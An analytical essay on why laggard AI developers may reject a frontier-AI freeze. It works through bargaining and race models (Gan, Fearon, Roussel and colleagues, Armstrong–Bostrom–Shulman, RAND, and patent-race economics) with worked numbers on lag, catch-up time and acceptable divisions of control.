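# Leaders, laggards and the distributive problem of freezing an AI race

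## What a freeze fixes, and who is ahead

A freeze on frontier AI is an agreement among the firms or states that build the most capable AI systems to stop making more capable ones. Until recently, mostly academics and critics of the industry wanted one. But in the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had all said they favoured slower progress, though they did not agree on how to get it.

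Firms behind the leaders answered that a halt would keep the leaders ahead. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects that whoever has the strongest model when a freeze begins would dominate the market. NPR reported his remarks in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), where it disclosed that it takes money from Anthropic.

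Bellamy's answer is consistent with believing that AI is dangerous. A firm can believe that everyone is moving too fast and would be better off slowing down, and still refuse an agreement that keeps it six months behind for as long as the agreement lasts. The distributive problem is this kind of disagreement over how to divide the gains from an agreement.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

The *leader* is the firm or state with the most capable AI systems at a given time. A *laggard* is a firm or state that is behind the leader and still competing. A *freeze* stops capability development by all parties, and a *pause* is a freeze that the parties intend to end. *Pacing* slows development without stopping it. The executives mostly talked of pacing, while Bellamy talked of a freeze. Pacing could affect a laggard quite differently from a freeze, because a firm that is still allowed to develop its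 systems can still gain ground.

Saying that a firm is "six months behind" mixes up three quantities that can vary separately. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two rival powers, distinguishes them. The *capability gap* is the difference in capability between leader and laggard at one moment. The *lag* is the time since the leader had the laggard's current capability. The *catch-up time* is how long the laggard would need to match the leader if only the leader stopped.

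Suppose the leader stands at 100 on some index of capability and the laggard at 88, and both have been gaining two points a month. The gap is 12 points, and the lag is six months, because the leader passed 88 six months ago. If the leader now stops and the laggard keeps gaining two points a month entirely through its own research, the laggard catches up in six months, which equals the lag.

But suppose only 0.4 of those two points come from the laggard's own research. The other 1.6 come from *diffusion*, the progress a laggard makes by learning from or copying the leader. Diffusion weakens as the laggard closes in, because there is less left to copy. When the gap is down to six points, diffusion adds 0.8 points a month, and near the end it adds almost nothing. The laggard covers the first six points in under four months and needs more than eight for the rest. So the same 12-point gap, with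 the same six-month lag, now takes about 12 months to close.

The arithmetic follows Gan's formula for a laggard whose own research runs at a constant speed:

*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

Here *T* is the catch-up time, *G* is the gap at the moment the leader halts, *a* is the laggard's own research speed, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month (in the example, 1.6/12, or about 13 percent). The catch-up time exceeds the lag by more when diffusion is larger relative to the laggard's own research.

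Gan's fuller version, in which research speeds up as computing power grows and models improve, assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, which imply that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the laggard's initial progress. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements, and calculated the diffusion share that would make them consistent. The result is sensitive to these inputs. In the constant-speed version, an assumed lag of four months implies a diffusion share of 94 percent, and a lag of eight months implies 58 percent. Catch-up can also be quicker than the lag suggests. In Gan's calibration, a laggard with as much computing power as the leader closes the same six-month lag in 4.4 months.

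Of the three quantities, a freeze keeps only the gap constant. The lag grows by a day every day. Catch-up time shrinks if both sides keep adding chips and data centres, because a laggard that broke the agreement would have more computing power to catch up with. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so the 12-month catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a year of full compliance and to 5.7 after two. A leader that signs to preserve its head start therefore gets a little less than it may think. The laggard doesn't benefit from the shorter catch-up time while it complies, and it stays 12 points behind.

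### Dividing the gains and keeping the bargain

Axios described the firms' predicament as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both held back. Each firm is afraid to stop because it cannot trust the others to stop too. Much of the American argument about China is likewise about how Washington would know that Beijing had complied.

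Bellamy objects to the terms themselves, though, so even perfect inspection would not satisfy him. Stricter enforcement would leave him worse off.

Scholars of international relations have long debated which of these obstacles does more to prevent cooperation. Stephen Krasner argued that it was disagreement over terms. In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), he examined how states had dealt with broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and remote sensing. In the hard cases, the states agreed on which outcomes to avoid but fought over which of the acceptable ones to adopt. In economic terms, they disagreed about where to settle on the Pareto frontier, the set of arrangements in which no party can gain without another losing.

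Relative power mostly settled that, and clever institutional design could not. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed about basic principles, as in radio broadcasting and remote sensing, no common regime emerged and the stronger states did as they pleased. Where power was more even, states wrote rules, which shifted when a new technology changed who was strong. If AI follows this pattern, a leader that is far enough ahead may see little reason to bargain.

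Once two countries have divided up the radio spectrum, as in Krasner's cases, neither gains much by using the other's frequencies, because the interference spoils both signals. But a party to a freeze may gain a great deal by continuing to train in secret, so agreeing on terms doesn't solve the problem of trust.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that cooperation faces both a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem, and that it was a mistake to choose between them. Negotiators can write almost any treaty in many ways, and states rank the versions differently. They must first bargain over which version to adopt and then enforce it.

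Fearon's model has two states and two possible deals. The first state gets *x* a year from the deal it prefers and a smaller amount, *y*, from the other. The second state gets 1 − *x* and 1 − *y* from the same deals, so its ranking is the reverse. Both states prefer either deal to no deal. Each holds out for its preferred deal, losing *c*₁ or *c*₂ a year without an agreement, until one of them gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cheating, once detected, ends cooperation for good. For an AI freeze, the two deals might be to stop today, which the leader prefers, or to stop once the laggard has caught up.

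The model's main result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants a durable agreement. Earlier theorists had held that cooperation comes more easily when the parties care about the future, because the threat of losing later benefits deters cheating. Fearon agrees about the cheating. But parties who care about the future also have more reason to hold out for better terms, since they will live with those terms for a long time. If neither side gives way at once, the expected delay before agreement is

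(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

where *r* is the rate at which the states discount the future. Take *x* = 0.7, *y* = 0.3 and costs of 0.2 a year for each side. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year the expected delay is four years. At 5 percent it is eight.

Applied to AI, this means a three-month pause leaves little to fight about, while a freeze that everyone expects to last makes each party's position on the day of signing matter a great deal. Laggards would probably delay signing and train as fast as they can in the meantime.

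The two obstacles also affect each other. Parties who expect no version of a deal to hold have no reason to bargain seriously, so an absence of hard bargaining over terms may only mean that nobody believes in the enforcement. And when the states are equally powerful, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce than an even one, because the side with the worse half has more to gain by reneging. A freeze that leaves the laggard far behind would on this logic need better monitoring than one between near equals. (A laggard that would suffer badly without any agreement is an exception: it will put up with more.)

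Fearon acknowledges that his restriction to two deals is artificial. It suits a dispute over whether to stop now or later, but is less suited to a negotiation in which the leader can offer money or access to its models to make an early stop acceptable. From here on, the focus is the distributive problem, including such offers, and compliance is discussed only where it changes what a party can get from the terms.

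### Positions in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close together at the front. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, alongside a version with fewer restrictions for approved users (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models, with a score of 65, on the composite index in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

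However, the order depends on the test. In a comparison in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (2026), Fable 5.2 led a coding benchmark with 69.9 percent, against 65.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61.2 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini led a benchmark of business workflows with 53.9 percent, followed by Fable with 51.4 and Astra with 41.4. Negotiations over a treaty that gave the leader special duties would start with an argument about which test to use.

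The order also changes with the month. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. In its data of May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro stood at 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156. Just behind came Meta's Muse Spark at 155, then three Chinese models: Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 152, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 at 150 each. The uncertainty around these scores is wide. Epoch's range for Muse Spark runs from 151 to 164 and overlaps most of the range for GPT-5.5 Pro. Still, taking the public scores at face value, a freeze in May would have fixed OpenAI in front and a freeze in November would have fixed Anthropic there. (The indices differ, so the comparison is rough.)

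The best evidence of how far the laggards trail the leaders concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. Many laggards release their models this way, and outsiders can test them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the organisation's own estimates of the gap since early 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave an estimate for hacking skills in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported another, made by the British government's AI institute. The most recent estimate, from December, is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

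| Date | What the tests covered | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average since January | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
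| December 2026 | General capability | 93 days | Raschka |

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days only because time passed, as it would during a freeze. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

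Lags at release have shown no obvious trend, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. The laggards have roughly kept pace with a fast-moving leader.

These figures probably understate how far behind the laggards are. The lag is longer on cyber and visual tasks than on the general indices. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to. It suggests, from imperfect data, that the public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly, which makes the models look weaker than they are.

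The lag is also a poor guide to how much work the laggards have left. Epoch's four-month lag corresponded to an average gap of eight index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. No published figure measures catch-up time, because no leader has yet stopped while the others continued.

These comparisons use public releases. Raschka points out that laboratories may reach the same scores earlier with unreleased models, and a freeze on training would lock in the gap between those models. A laggard would then have to judge the terms without knowing how large a gap it was accepting. Fearon observes that bargainers with private information can bluff, and a leader that wanted an early stop would have some reason to understate its lead.

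## When each side gains more from a freeze than from racing

A party deciding whether to sign a freeze has to compare the position it would hold under the freeze with its uncertain prospects in the race if nobody signs.

Each party's potential gain or loss depends on two shares of the prize. Its *race share* is the portion it expects if the race continues, and its *frozen share* is the portion it holds if a freeze fixes positions.

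### The acceptance condition

Most of the terms used here come from Gan's model. Survival is worth *Y* to a country, and strategic control is worth a further *Z*. A catastrophe destroys both. Developing AI costs *c* and pausing costs *d*. The probability of catastrophe is *p*₀ if neither country advances, *p*₁ if one does and *p*₂ if both do. Each country expects a share *χ* of control when neither has pulled far ahead of the other.

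| Situation | Payoff to a country | With Gan's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | (1 − *p*₀)(*Y* + *χZ*) − *d* | 2.5 |
| Both race | (1 − *p*₂)(*Y* + *χZ*) − *c* | 1.0 |
| It advances and the rival waits | (1 − *p*₁)(*Y* + *Z*) − *c* | 3.2 |
| It waits and the rival advances | (1 − *p*₁)*Y* − *d* | 0.6 |

In the right-hand column, *Y* is 1, *Z* is 4 and *χ* is one half. The risks are 10, 20 and 40 percent, and the costs are 0.8 for developing and 0.2 for pausing. Gan chose these values for illustration and acknowledges that no evidence guides the choice of *Y* and *Z*.

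The same *χ* appears whether both countries pause or both race. In other words, Gan assumes that a freeze preserves the shares that the parties would have expected from racing. The gain from pausing together is then

(*p*₂ − *p*₀)(*Y* + *χZ*) + *c* − *d*

which is positive for any *χ*, as long as pausing is safer and cheaper than racing. Unequal shares change only the size of the gain. If the leader's share is 60 percent, it gains 1.62 from a mutual pause and the laggard gains 1.38. The laggard's smaller gain makes cheating more attractive to it, and Gan finds that the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after 2.9 months, compared with 18.9 when the shares are equal. But before those costs, neither country has any reason to refuse.

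That is a convenient assumption for studying verification, but it assumes away the objection that Bellamy raised on behalf of firms that are behind. In a race the laggard might overtake the leader, and under a freeze it can't. So the two shares need separate symbols. Write *r* for a party's race share, *f* for its frozen share, and *p*_R and *p*_F for the risks of catastrophe under a race and a freeze. The party accepts the freeze if

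(1 − *p*_F)(*Y* + *fZ*) − *d* ≥ (1 − *p*_R)(*Y* + *rZ*) − *c*

For a side to accept a freeze, its frozen position must be worth at least as much to it as its position in the race. Both values are weighted by the chance of avoiding catastrophe in each case and are net of costs. The *acceptance range* is the set of divisions of the prize that meet this condition for both sides.

### A freeze that the laggard refuses

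This hypothetical example keeps Gan's values of 1 for survival and 4 for control but uses new shares and risks. The leader expects 60 percent of control from a race, and the laggard expects 40 percent. The risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if they race and 2 percent if they freeze, and each side loses 0.2 either way.

| Outcome | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Race, with expected shares of 60 and 40 percent | 3.03 | 2.27 |
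| Freeze at 60 and 40 percent | 3.13 | 2.35 |
| Freeze at 75 and 25 percent | 3.72 | 1.76 |

If the freeze preserved the race shares, as Gan assumes, both sides would gain a little. With freeze shares of 75 and 25 percent instead, the leader gains 0.69 and the laggard loses 0.51. The laggard therefore refuses, and is right to, even though it agrees with the leader about every risk and trusts the leader to comply.

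Since the leader gains more than the laggard loses, it can offer the laggard a *side payment* and still gain overall. A side payment is anything of value given to a party for accepting terms it would otherwise refuse, and money is the simplest form. If the leader pays up front, any amount between 0.51 and 0.69 leaves both sides better off than racing.

Without a payment, both countries accept a freeze only if the leader's share of control is frozen between 57.4 and 62 percent. This range is narrow because the leader needs at least 57.4 percent and the laggard needs at least 38 percent. The freeze lowers the risk by only three percentage points, and the two countries' survival and the control they are contesting are worth 6 in total, so the freeze creates 0.18 of new value. Moving 15 percentage points of control from the laggard to the leader transfers about 0.59, so the parties are disputing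 a transfer more than three times as large as the total value the freeze creates.

### How danger changes the bargain

Gan's risks are 10 percent for a freeze and 40 percent for a race. Using them instead of the hypothetical risks, along with Gan's costs, lowers the laggard's payoff from racing to 0.76. The laggard will then accept any frozen share above about 2 percent, and the 75/25 freeze it refused before now gives it a payoff of 1.60.

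Racing is both more dangerous and more expensive on these numbers, and it helps to separate the two effects:

| Risk under a freeze and a race | Cost of a freeze and a race | Lowest share the laggard accepts | Lowest share the leader accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 5% | 0.2 and 0.2 | 38% | 57% |
| 2% and 5% | 0.2 and 0.8 | 23% | 42% |
| 10% and 40% | 0.2 and 0.2 | 18% | 32% |
| 10% and 40% | 0.2 and 0.8 | 2% | 15% |

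Danger alone lowers the laggard's minimum from 38 to 18 percent. The saving on development costs accounts for the rest of the drop, so the third row is a better guide than the fourth for a reader who doubts that a freeze would save a laggard much money. In both rows the laggard accepts the 75/25 freeze without any payment. With the low costs and a 2 percent risk under the freeze, it would accept that split once it put the risk of racing at about 25 percent.

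The more dangerous the parties believe racing to be, the more they expect to gain from stopping, and the less the division of control matters by comparison. Placing a higher value on survival has the same effect, but that value has to be very high to make up for a small risk. In the example with risks of 2 and 5 percent, the laggard would accept a quarter of the control only if survival were worth at least 18, or four and a half times as much as complete control.

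The parties may also disagree about the danger. A laggard that thinks the risks are 2 and 5 percent will still ask for at least 0.51, whatever the leader believes. But a leader that thinks they are 10 and 40 percent would pay up to 1.56 for the 75/25 freeze, about three times the laggard's minimum, even with no saving on costs. The two can therefore reach a deal even if the laggard doesn't share the leader's fears, provided the leader is willing to pay based on its own estimate of the risks.

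The acceptance condition compares a world in which both sides stop with one in which neither does, but a party deciding alone whether to hold back faces a different choice. If it expects its rival to keep racing, its own restraint may do little to prevent a catastrophe that would hit both. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the shared catastrophe is. That result is compatible with the argument above, because fear of catastrophe can make a party more willing to sign an agreement that binds everyone without making it more willing to stop alone.

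Extreme danger can also weaken enforcement. Gan's agreement relies on each country's threat to resume development if it catches the other cheating. Gan takes the physical side of the model from a scenario in which a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause carries 2.3 percent. At those risks the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a secret advance, so its threat isn't credible until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. The danger that might lead a laggard to sign very unequal terms could therefore also protect it from retaliation if it cheats.

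### When the leader pauses and the laggard doesn't

Gan takes the shares of control as given. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives each side's chance of winning from its position. It models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant thinking.

Their formulas use the capability gap, *Δ*, and a measure of technological uncertainty, *σ*. When *σ* is large, being ahead is a weaker guide to who will win. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

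*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*))

A state's safety level, *s*, is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, so a racing state that wins causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^*B*, where *B* = (1 − *s*)/*σ*. A state that wins safely gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*. Roussel and colleagues allow *C* to exceed 1 because losing control of a superintelligence could do more harm than victory does good.

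Each state then has two thresholds for *C*. It pauses alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*Q* / (1 − *s*) − 1

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*Q* / (1 − *s*) − 1

Here *Q* is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. The leader is more likely to win, so *Q* is larger for the laggard and both of the laggard's thresholds are higher. A catastrophe therefore has to look worse to make the laggard stop than to make the leader stop.

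The thresholds produce four strategic worlds. In Safe Harmony, catastrophe is so harmful that both states pause. In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. In Trust, each state pauses only if it can count on the other to pause, and otherwise races. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Take *W* = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, with *s* = 0.85, *σ* = 0.2 and a gap of 0.2. The leader would win an even contest 73 percent of the time. Its thresholds are −0.05 against a pausing rival and 0.70 against a racing one, while the laggard's are 1.57 and 3.63. At a catastrophe cost of 1, the formulas give these payoffs, with the leader's first:

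| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.50, 0.31 |
| Leader races | 0.60, 0.02 | 0.47, 0.08 |

The leader does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does. The laggard does better by racing, whatever the leader does. This is Subversion.

The laggard's choice to race follows from how the model assigns risk. Racing against a pausing leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 27 to 44 percent. Only the winner's carelessness can cause a catastrophe, and the laggard still loses more than half the time to a leader that has taken every precaution, so its racing ends in catastrophe only about 7 percent of the time. A leader racing alone would gain less, raising its chance of winning from 73 to 85 percent, and would cause a catastrophe more often, about 13 percent of the time.

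When two states are exactly level, their thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16, so at a catastrophe cost of 1 each would pause if it trusted the other to pause. Inspections could provide that trust. With a gap of 0.2, inspections aren't enough, because the laggard would race even if it knew for certain that the leader had stopped. The laggard gains 0.04 by racing, and the leader loses 0.23. A side payment between those two amounts would make both better off with a pause, if the leader could make it conditional on the laggard's pausing.

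The laggard would also pause if losing were less bad. At a catastrophe cost of 1, the winner's advantage would have to fall to about 0.78, so the loser of a safe race could expect at least 22 percent of what the winner gets. (In the model, this doesn't reduce the winner's payoff. If the leader had to hand over the 22 percent itself, its own calculation would change too.) Greater certainty about the technology makes the laggard less willing to pause. Halving *σ* to 0.1 raises its threshold against a pausing leader from 1.57 to 3.56, because racing then improves its chances by much more, from 12 to 38 percent.

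The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The 15 percent figure comes from the authors' reading of surveys about the dangers of advanced AI in general. In the model, states choose only once, whereas real states could pause now and race later. The authors expect that if states could choose repeatedly, pausing would be rational only until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of the rival.

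A more serious difficulty in applying the model to a freeze is that its mutual pause doesn't fix positions. Somebody still builds superintelligence, safely, and 73 percent of the time it is the leader. The laggard keeps the same 27 percent chance it would have in a mutual race. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption here as Gan, so they probably understate the laggard's resistance to a freeze. If a freeze left the laggard with the equivalent of a 10 percent chance, the cost of catastrophe at which it would stop alongside the leader would rise from 1.57 to about 4.1.

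Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising since 2023. They cite that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the creation of government safety institutes, and a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI put humanity at risk. This evidence shows the direction of opinion, but not whether any government's estimate has passed a threshold. Much of it also comes from the United States, whereas in Subversion the laggard's estimate decides whether both sides stop.

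### Models without a freeze

Roussel and colleagues build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which teams can't stop and decide only how careful to be. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which determines how likely it is to avoid disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with zero.

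Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and each regards the other's victory as no better than disaster. The laggard can score 0.4 by abandoning safety altogether, so the leader has to keep its safety level just under 0.2 to stay ahead. It wins, but the risk of disaster is about 80 percent. A larger lead would let it be more careful, and with a gap of 1 it could take every precaution.

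This matters for the acceptance condition because the risk of racing is no longer fixed but rises as the gap narrows. Near equals would have more to gain from a freeze than a leader and a distant laggard, and less difference in position to argue about. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams, greater enmity and better information about the teams' capabilities can increase the danger. The last finding complicates a freeze, since inspectors would have to collect that information. If the parties shared it and the talks then collapsed, the race could become more dangerous than before.

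Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, asked when two countries would develop AI at a normal pace rather than an accelerated one. Their report comes from RAND, an American research organisation. One of the two countries is certain to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost, *k*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

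(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *k*

The left side is what a country can expect to gain by accelerating alone. If the shared cost is larger, neither country wants to accelerate while the other holds back, so each needs only to be confident that the other will hold back. With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, the threshold is a shared cost of 1.2. This agrees with the earlier result that greater danger makes restraint easier to agree on. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which uses a separate RAND model, likewise suggests that cumulative risks could create the conditions for cooperation to support nonproliferation.

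Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose between holding back and accelerating in every round until one of them succeeds. Restraint is then easier to sustain when success is likely to be far off and countries do better by holding back in the meantime. But firms sell each improved model as soon as it is ready, so they probably do better by accelerating before then, and a long wait would make restraint harder.

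The two countries in this model are identical, with even odds if they move at the same pace, so there is no laggard who might refuse the terms of a freeze. The authors leave unequal payoffs to later work. The model still shows why the payoff for coming second matters. In the numerical example, with a shared cost of 0.9, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when second place is worth 4, but not when it is worth more than 5.5.

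## What the laggard gives up by stopping now

A laggard that signs a freeze gives up capability it would soon have gained through its own research and by copying what the leader can already do. It also gives up what it would have learned from the leader's further progress, and any chance of overtaking the leader. Some of these losses are much larger than others.

In the earlier example, the laggard stands at 88 and the leader at 100, and both gain two points a month. The laggard would reach 112 after a year of racing, so it would give up 24 points in a one-year freeze.

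If the leader alone had stopped, the laggard would have gained 12 points in about a year and caught up at 100. Nearly five of those points would have come from its own research, at 0.4 a month, and about seven from copying what the leader could do when it stopped. The laggard would have gained the other 12 points only because the leader continued to 124, which gave it more to copy.

After that year of racing, the laggard would still be 12 points behind. Freezing now would therefore leave it 24 points less capable, at 88 instead of 112, but wouldn't change its rank. The lost capability matters because customers would pay more for the stronger model, but the leader would give up the same amount.

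### How a laggard closes the gap

The split between research and copying comes from Gan's catch-up model, in which own research closes a fixed number of points a month, *a*, and diffusion a fixed fraction, *δ*, of the remaining gap. If the gap is *G*₀ when the leader halts, then *t* months later it is

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/*δ*)e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*

Write *u* for *δG*₀/*a*, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. The catch-up time *T* is then ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*. A laggard that was keeping pace before the halt was moving at *a* + *δG*₀, so its lag was *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives

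*T* / lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

The right side depends only on *u*, so the lag and the catch-up time are enough to calculate how much the laggard depends on diffusion. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, the ratio is 2 and *u* is about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies *u*/(1 + *u*), or about 80 percent, of the laggard's progress at the moment the leader halts. The laggard closes 41 percent of the gap within three months and 69 percent within six, then takes another six months to close the rest.

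Since both times are scenario inputs, the 80 percent doesn't tell us how much any actual laggard copies.

### "We could have caught up"

A laggard could catch up if it continued while the leader stopped, but refusing a freeze normally means that both continue. Whether the laggard then catches up depends on how it has been keeping pace. The table compares two laggards, each 12 points behind and gaining two points a month.

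| | Laggard living on diffusion | Laggard with strong research |
|---|---|---|
| Own research, points a month | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Diffusion at a 12-point gap, points a month | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| If the leader halts | Level after 12 months | Level in under 7 months |
| If the leader keeps gaining 2 points a month | Stays 12 points behind | Stays 12 points behind |
| If the leader slows to 1 point a month | Settles 4.5 points behind | Overtakes after 15 months |

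The last two rows use Gan's rule for a leader that keeps moving at speed *ν*. The gap drifts towards (*ν* − *a*)/*δ*, so the laggard overtakes only if its own research is faster than the leader's. Diffusion can bring the laggard close to the leader but not past it, because the laggard has nothing to copy from a rival that is level or behind.

So the laggard that relies on diffusion loses less rank in a freeze than it may claim. The laggard with strong research of its own has a better case, because it would pass a leader that stumbled. If its research added 2.2 points a month instead of 1.6, it would pass even a leader at full speed in just under three years.

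While the leader keeps its pace, the size of a laggard's lag doesn't show whether it depends on diffusion. The fairly steady lag of open-weight models fits either case. Computing power is a better clue. In Gan's fuller model, a laggard with no diffusion needs half the leader's computing power to hold a six-month lag. The diffusion-dependent laggard's own research is worth only what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would produce. A laggard that has kept up on a small fraction of the leader's chips is therefore probably copying a lot.

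Catching up might not help such a laggard much either. In one of Gan's runs, the laggard cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the waiting leader. It then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader resumes on schedule and, less than four months later, still reaches the end of the race first.

Racing also leaves this laggard vulnerable if the leader becomes more secretive. If the leader tightened its security and halved the diffusion rate, the gap would grow from 12 points towards 24, whereas a freeze would hold it at 12. A laggard that expects more secrecy could therefore stay closer to the leader by stopping now than by racing.

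A laggard can also win by luck, because research is uncertain. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, even a clear laggard had about a one-in-four chance of winning. Economists have studied when such a chance is worth pursuing.

### When a trailing competitor fights on

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, asked when a firm that is behind in a patent race should keep spending. They concluded that the firm needs some chance of leapfrogging (becoming the favourite before the race ends), not just some chance of winning.

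In their simplest model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with its accumulated experience, and all firms gain experience at the same rate. The patent is valuable enough to repay one firm's research but not two firms'. The firm that started earlier always has more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. Both firms can foresee that the follower will have to quit then, so the follower quits at the outset, however small the leader's head start and even if its own odds of making the discovery are nearly as good.

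Dividing the research into two stages can change this, because a follower may get lucky and finish the preliminary stage first, and the former leader may then have to quit. Depending on the costs and odds, the follower quits immediately, competes until a certain date, or stays in unless the leader makes the preliminary discovery early enough.

Delayed information also makes leapfrogging possible. In the third model, each firm sees its rival's move from last period but not its current one. A firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. Tied firms both take two steps. A follower gambles if it is one step behind and drops out if it is further back.

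Suppose the patent is worth 20, and taking one step costs 1 while taking two at once costs 3. The leader is three steps from the end and the follower is four. The follower then drops out with probability 8/9 and otherwise takes two steps. The leader takes one step with probability 3/7, which is just often enough for the follower's two steps to break even, so the follower's expected profit from the whole race is zero.

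On that reasoning, a laggard that stops gives up nothing. But AI laggards are better placed than laggards in a patent race, which has only one prize, because an AI firm can sell a model that is six months behind, and diffusion makes it cheaper to stay in the race. Leapfrogging also seems possible, since a new training method could work like the preliminary discovery in the two-stage model, and laboratories can hide unreleased models from their rivals. A laggard that expects a new method to let it catch up loses more from a freeze than its present lag would suggest.

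Other models make the laggard's prospects look worse. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each competitor values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds technological uncertainty, and the leader makes greater efforts than the follower. If leaders try harder, racing tends to widen the gap, and a freeze would stop the laggard from falling further behind.

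Efforts in the 1987 model also rise as the gap narrows. In Kassab and Xie's (2025) laboratory study, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players similarly put in the most effort when they were tied. Laggards just behind the leader are therefore likely to lose the most from a freeze, because they have a real chance of overtaking and are already spending heavily to do so.

### Why a laggard cuts corners

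A laggard can also improve its chances of winning by taking less care. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. As in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a state's performance is its capability, *x*, minus the safety level it chooses, *s*. But here the better performer is only more likely to win, not certain to. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

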